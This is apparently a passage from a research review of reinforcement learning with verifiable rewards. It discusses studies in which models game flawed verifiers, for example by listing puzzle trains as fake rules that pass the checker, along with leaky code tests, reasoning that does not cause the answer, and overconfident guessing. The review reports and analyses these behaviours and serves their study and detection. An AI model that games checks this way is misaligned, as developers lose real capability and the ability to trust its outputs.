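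Under ordinary GRPO, a model sometimes became harder to prompt into using a strategy before it had learned to use that strategy unprompted. Cui and colleagues therefore also reinforce successful attempts with the instructions left in the prompt. The experiments cover only Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics.

### How reliably can strategies be identified?

Most of these findings rely on a language model to read and label the reasoning. For broad strategies, the labels usually match people's. Pang and Wang checked 100 responses by hand and agreed with their judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 96. A member of Lu's team agreed with o4-mini's label for the method of summing in 37 of 40 cases.

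However, agreement doesn't show that the categories are right. Pang and Wang's judge had a third label for responses that got stuck repeating themselves, and Pang and Wang counted these responses as enumeration. According to the judge's instructions, such a response may have started with valid derivation, so some of the apparent switch to guessing may be derivation that went wrong and never finished. Counting stuck responses as enumeration also links enumeration to failure by construction, because a stuck response rarely gives an answer. Reporting them separately would show how much this affects the results.

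Judges are less reliable at finding mistakes. Lu and colleagues' checker agreed with o4-mini on whether a derivation contained an error in only 25 of 30 cases. o4-mini reported errors in 90% of the RLVR-trained 7B model's responses to the most complex association questions, yet the model answered about a third of those questions correctly. Either some correct answers came from faulty reasoning or o4-mini reported errors that weren't there.

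A model can also keep using a strategy after it stops describing it. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote, for example, that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without such comments. Someone who counted only explicit checks would wrongly conclude that it had stopped checking.

Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict a response's strategy from the model's internal activity rather than its wording. For the model trained only on many-to-one functions, the classifier did better than chance before the model had written any reasoning. For the mixed model, it did so only after the model had analysed the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model may settle on a strategy before considering the problem. But the classifier learned from the judge's labels, so errors in those labels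 affect its predictions, and a pattern that predicts a strategy may not cause it.

A model may also visibly change its strategy while much of its internal processing stays the same. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves results by changing the distribution of outputs, not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that models already have strategies they seldom use. Whether the reasoning a model writes down actually produces its answer is a separate question.

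## How do flaws and gaps in the reward change what is learned?

RLVR reinforces whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. If one trick passes the verifier on many problems, training can teach a model to use the trick instead of reasoning. Scattered errors in a verifier seem to do much less harm, at least in short runs on small models. Even when every reward is correct, models often reach the right answer without relying on the reasoning they write.

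### Listing the trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that describe several trains and their cars, and state which trains go east and which go west. The model must write a logical rule that separates the two groups. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead wrote the equivalent of "train 0 goes east".

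That answer is right about both trains, so it passes a verifier that checks only the trains in the puzzle, but it is useless for any other train. Some models wrote the list so that it looked like a rule, such as "a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or car 1_1", and so on through the cars.

To catch these answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, keep their colours and other properties, and check the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but an answer that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails afterwards.

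The renaming test can still miss an answer that only lists the eastbound trains. A model could identify each one by its properties ("has a long red car, or has a short blue car with three wheels"), and the answer would still pass after the renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would be a stricter check.

### Two runs with different verifiers

The paper's best evidence comes from two training runs. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B, taken from the stage before its own RLVR, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. One copy got its rewards from the ordinary verifier and the other from a verifier that renamed everything first, but the set-up was otherwise the same. Throughout both runs, the researchers recorded the reward each verifier would give, up to a maximum of 10.

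In the run with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score with renaming levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

Because only the verifier differed between the runs, its flaw very probably caused the shortcuts. The paper reports one run of each kind, on one model and one family of puzzles, so it provides weaker evidence about how often or how soon a flawed verifier leads to shortcuts.

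The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why a shortcut can spread. If seven attempts to solve a hard puzzle properly fail and one list passes, the list gets an advantage of +2.65, and the same shortcut will work on the next puzzle. This differs from the return to guessing on digit strings, where the verifier rejected the wrong guesses.

### Shortcuts in existing models

Helff and colleagues also tested 14 existing models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of complexity. They found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the shortcuts, but the other models also produced more at the harder levels, with about 4 in the easier levels and 128 in the harder ones.

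GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computation may go into finding ways around the verifier. Most of it evidently went into real solutions, though, because the share of puzzles for which the model found a rule that still worked after renaming rose from about 55% to 80%, an increase of roughly 250 puzzles.

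The paper's results don't fully support its broader claim that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B went through RLVR and produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, produced 13. Helff and colleagues also had to assume which training methods OpenAI used for its models.

Their description of Mistral's Ministral 3 models as reasoning models trained without RLVR also looks doubtful. They found no shortcuts in these models. According to Mistral's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), the company trained the Reasoning versions with GRPO on question-and-answer pairs covering mathematics, programming and visual problems. A second stage used rubrics and a model judge. The Instruct versions went through neither stage.

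Helff and colleagues don't specify which versions of the Ministral models they tested. The Reasoning versions had almost certainly been through RLVR and would be further counterexamples, while the Instruct versions would belong with the ordinary chatbots in the comparison. Either way, only about half to three-fifths of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, so these models had fewer chances to pass the verifier by any method.

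### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Test suites that miss bugs create a similar problem. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by starting from 0, so it fails on lists with only negative numbers. If no test uses such a list, the verifier will accept this program every time the model writes it. A verifier that made mistakes at random would sometimes reject it, so the errors would tend to average out.

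Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such errors affect training, and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 basic Python problems from MBPP. Five runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and five used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang tested all the models on 292 other tasks, using the larger kind of test suite.

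The weak tests made almost no difference. Models trained with them scored 0.20 percentage points lower on average, and the statistical upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, well below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. This is only partly reassuring, because training improved the models by only about 2 points, and a loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of that.

The weak tests did reward a lot of bad code. Before training, Zhang had identified 77 tasks whose tests let wrong programs through. On these tasks, 46% of the rewarded attempts failed a larger test suite, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these failures and judged 48% to be actually wrong. The rest failed because of faults in the larger suite, such as rejecting correct code or using inputs that the task didn't allow.

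Training doesn't seem to have taught the models these mistakes, since untrained models already made them and false positives stayed at about 15% of rewarded attempts throughout training. On the task with the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one that earned the reward. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no increase in false positives. For one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, the experiment would probably have missed a rise as large as four percentage points.

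A flawed verifier had a large effect on the train puzzles and little effect here, likely because listing the trains works on every puzzle, whereas starting from 0 helps on only one programming task. Earlier experiments that Zhang cites fit this explanation. In one, random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little damage, while in another, systematic false positives in arithmetic could make training collapse. But Helff and colleagues' model was also several times larger, and larger models may be better at finding exploits.

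Developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the larger suite. This share predicted well where wrong code would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

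### Learning only from rejected answers

A developer who can't improve a verifier may still be able to use its rejections, which are more reliable than its acceptances. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference. Every Qwen3-4B program that failed the public tests for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, was wrong, but so were 21% of those that passed. For zebra puzzles, with a verifier that checked only the format and the permitted values, 73% of accepted answers were wrong.

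Their method, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. The difficulty is that making one wrong answer less likely may only make another wrong answer more likely. NOPO therefore adjusts how strongly it pushes against each rejected attempt:

strength = (accepted attempts / group size) × 2 / (1 + (reference probability / current probability)^β)

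If the verifier accepts 4 attempts out of 16, the first factor is 0.25. If it accepts none, the factor is 0 and the method ignores the group, because nothing shows that the model can produce a better attempt. The second factor is 1 when the model is as likely to write the attempt as the reference model is, and it shrinks as the attempt becomes less likely, at a rate controlled by β. With β = 1, an attempt that is one-ninth as likely under the model as under the reference model gets a factor of 0.2.

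The table shows how Qwen3-4B did on two sets of programming problems, as the percentage solved at least once.

| Test | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| CodeContests | 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
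| LiveCodeBench | 512 | 42.3 | 41.7 | 50.9 |

GRPO was still the better choice for a single answer, even though it treated every accepted program as correct. NOPO did much better with many attempts, but the available tests can't reliably pick out a correct program from 512 attempts.

These results also don't show that false positives caused GRPO's losses at 512 attempts. GRPO can narrow the range of problems a model solves even when the verifier is accurate, and training only on failures may keep a model's answers more varied regardless of the verifier. Xu and colleagues could separate the effect of false positives from that of the training method by repeating the comparison with complete tests.

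NOPO also needs a verifier that catches a good share of the errors. On olympiad mathematics, the model checked its own answers and flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO solved slightly more of these problems within 16 attempts than NOPO did, 77.0% compared with 76.5%.

### Does the model use its written reasoning?

Even if every reward is correct, an outcome reward doesn't directly encourage a model to write reasoning that it uses to reach its answer or that others can follow. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of each property.

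*Causal importance of reasoning* measures how much the model's answer depends on what it wrote first. The software cuts the reasoning off after each token and calculates how likely the model then is to give its eventual answer. It compares this probability, p_k, with the probability after the full reasoning, p_full:

causal importance = average over all cut-off points of JS(p_k, p_full)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% before it starts reasoning and that probability never changes, the score is 0. If the probability stays at 10% until the last line and then jumps to 90%, each earlier cut-off point contributes about 0.53 bits.

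*Sufficiency of reasoning* measures whether the reasoning is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, answers from the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to mirror a grid with the rows 8 5 5 and 7 6 4, then keep the last two columns. Reasoning that writes out the mirrored rows, 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, gives the second model intermediate results to use, while "Apply each operation in order" gives it none.

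Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17, so RLVR didn't reliably improve either property. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B's entire reasoning for a number puzzle was "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions.

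Many of these tasks may not need written reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended up low, those copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote reasoning. On the remaining tasks, the copies that wrote reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

Harder problems gave a different result. After the model was trained on the most difficult level of MATH, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. This fits the idea that a model learns to use its reasoning when it needs it.

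But neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with the wrong corners, gave it a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and also got 4.5.

Both measures improved when Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate only 64 good explanations by o3-mini before starting reinforcement learning on eight tasks with scores near zero. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency ended at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1, and accuracy also rose. Adding either measure to the reward also made the reasoning clearer and more important to the answer, with little change in accuracy.

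### Rewarding the steps

Process rewards are a more direct way to improve the reasoning. In their story experiments, Zhu and colleagues gave full reward only when the whole trace was correct, which works when a program has every step in advance. VeriLogic, which Chen and colleagues built for logic questions, uses Lean to check proofs that the model writes itself.

For each question, the model writes one argument that the statement is true, another that it is false, and a third that the answer is unknown. It also decides which argument succeeds. If it claims that the statement is true or false, it must supply a Lean proof. Each argument earns its own reward, based on whether the model judged it correctly, whether Lean accepted any proof, and whether everything agrees with the final answer. The update then combines two advantages:

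advantage of a token = advantage of the whole response + λ × advantage of the argument that contains the token

A model can therefore get credit for a sound argument even if its final answer is wrong. The setting λ controls how much this credit counts.

Chen and colleagues added the parts of the system to Qwen3-8B one at a time and measured its average accuracy on six sets of logic questions.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
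|---|---|
| Original questions, no training | 80.70 |
| Questions translated into Lean, no training | 90.00 |
| Translation and GRPO with an outcome reward | 92.70 |
| Translation and GRPO with rewards for each argument | 93.67 |
| The same, with proof repairs during the test | 96.53 |

In one comparison, rewarding the arguments added only 0.97 points, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions. Translating the questions helped much more, and letting the model repair its proofs in response to Lean's error messages also helped more.

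An accurate check on a step can evidently do harm if the update reinforces the wrong text. When Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments, accuracy fell to 72.75%. When they spread each argument's reward over the whole response, accuracy was 90.76%, lower than with no process reward.

The method has other limitations. The researchers kept only questions that they could translate into valid Lean, and kept those with a true or false answer only if Lean had also accepted a proof of that answer. The scores therefore don't show how well the system would handle questions that are hard to formalise. The full system allows up to three extra repairs for each failed proof, which takes more computation. Lean can't confirm an answer of "unknown" in this set-up, because failing to find a proof doesn't mean that none exists. When the models had to answer without writing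 any reasoning, VeriLogic's average lead over the best alternative was less than one point for each of the three models tested.

### Random rewards that raise scores

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random or wrong rewards could raise some models' math scores. If so, higher scores after RLVR don't prove that the model learned from correct rewards. Zhang describes the gains on MATH-500 from random rewards as large, and attributes them to a bias in GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a probability.

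Suppose the limit stops an update once a token's probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push the token up as often as down, but only the downward pushes run into the limit, so the token becomes more likely on average. Training can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, which will raise its score if those habits are good.

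Later experiments with random rewards have had mixed results. In the ScaleLogic study, random rewards slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's scores on outside benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, they raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on translated questions from 90.00% to 91.94%, while the real outcome reward raised it to 92.70%. Chen and colleagues take the difference as evidence that a meaningful reward helps. But the gain from random rewards was 72% as large as the gain from the real reward, so most of the improvement from GRPO in that experiment may not have depended on which answers were right.

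Memorised test questions may explain part of the gains on older benchmarks. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 80% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems, while a small Llama model got 2.8% right. The Qwen model got none right on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

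This strongly suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many MATH-500 problems before, which makes MATH-500 a poor test of whether a Qwen model has learned to reason better. The comparison with AIME exaggerates the contrast, since AIME problems are also much harder and there are only 30 of them. The test doesn't show that random rewards work by bringing out memorised answers.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

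The usual reward also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, 0, so guessing can only help. Tu and colleagues argue that RLVR tends to make models attempt more questions and express more confidence, sometimes without making them more accurate.

Their own figures on factual questions suggest that reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for a version trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 63 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. On the questions all three attempted, each was about 17% accurate. DeepSeek-R1 also left far fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 (81 compared with 480), but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%). Its confidence was also a better guide to whether it was right.

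Tu and colleagues argue that researchers often overstate the gains from RLVR by giving the trained model more attempts than the original, or by using different prompts and settings. When they retested several published models under uniform conditions, Open-RS3-1.5B's score on the 2024 AIME fell from the reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and STILL-3-1.5B's fell from 39.3% to 31.5%.

Of the 14 results that Tu and colleagues compare, 8 were lower in the retest and 6 were higher. The comparison covers only trained models, so it shows that published scores can be unreliable but doesn't measure how much of the improvement over the original models would disappear. To measure that, they recommend testing the original and trained models with the same number of attempts and at least three random seeds, counting unanswered questions separately, and including at least one test that the model is unlikely to have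 seen.
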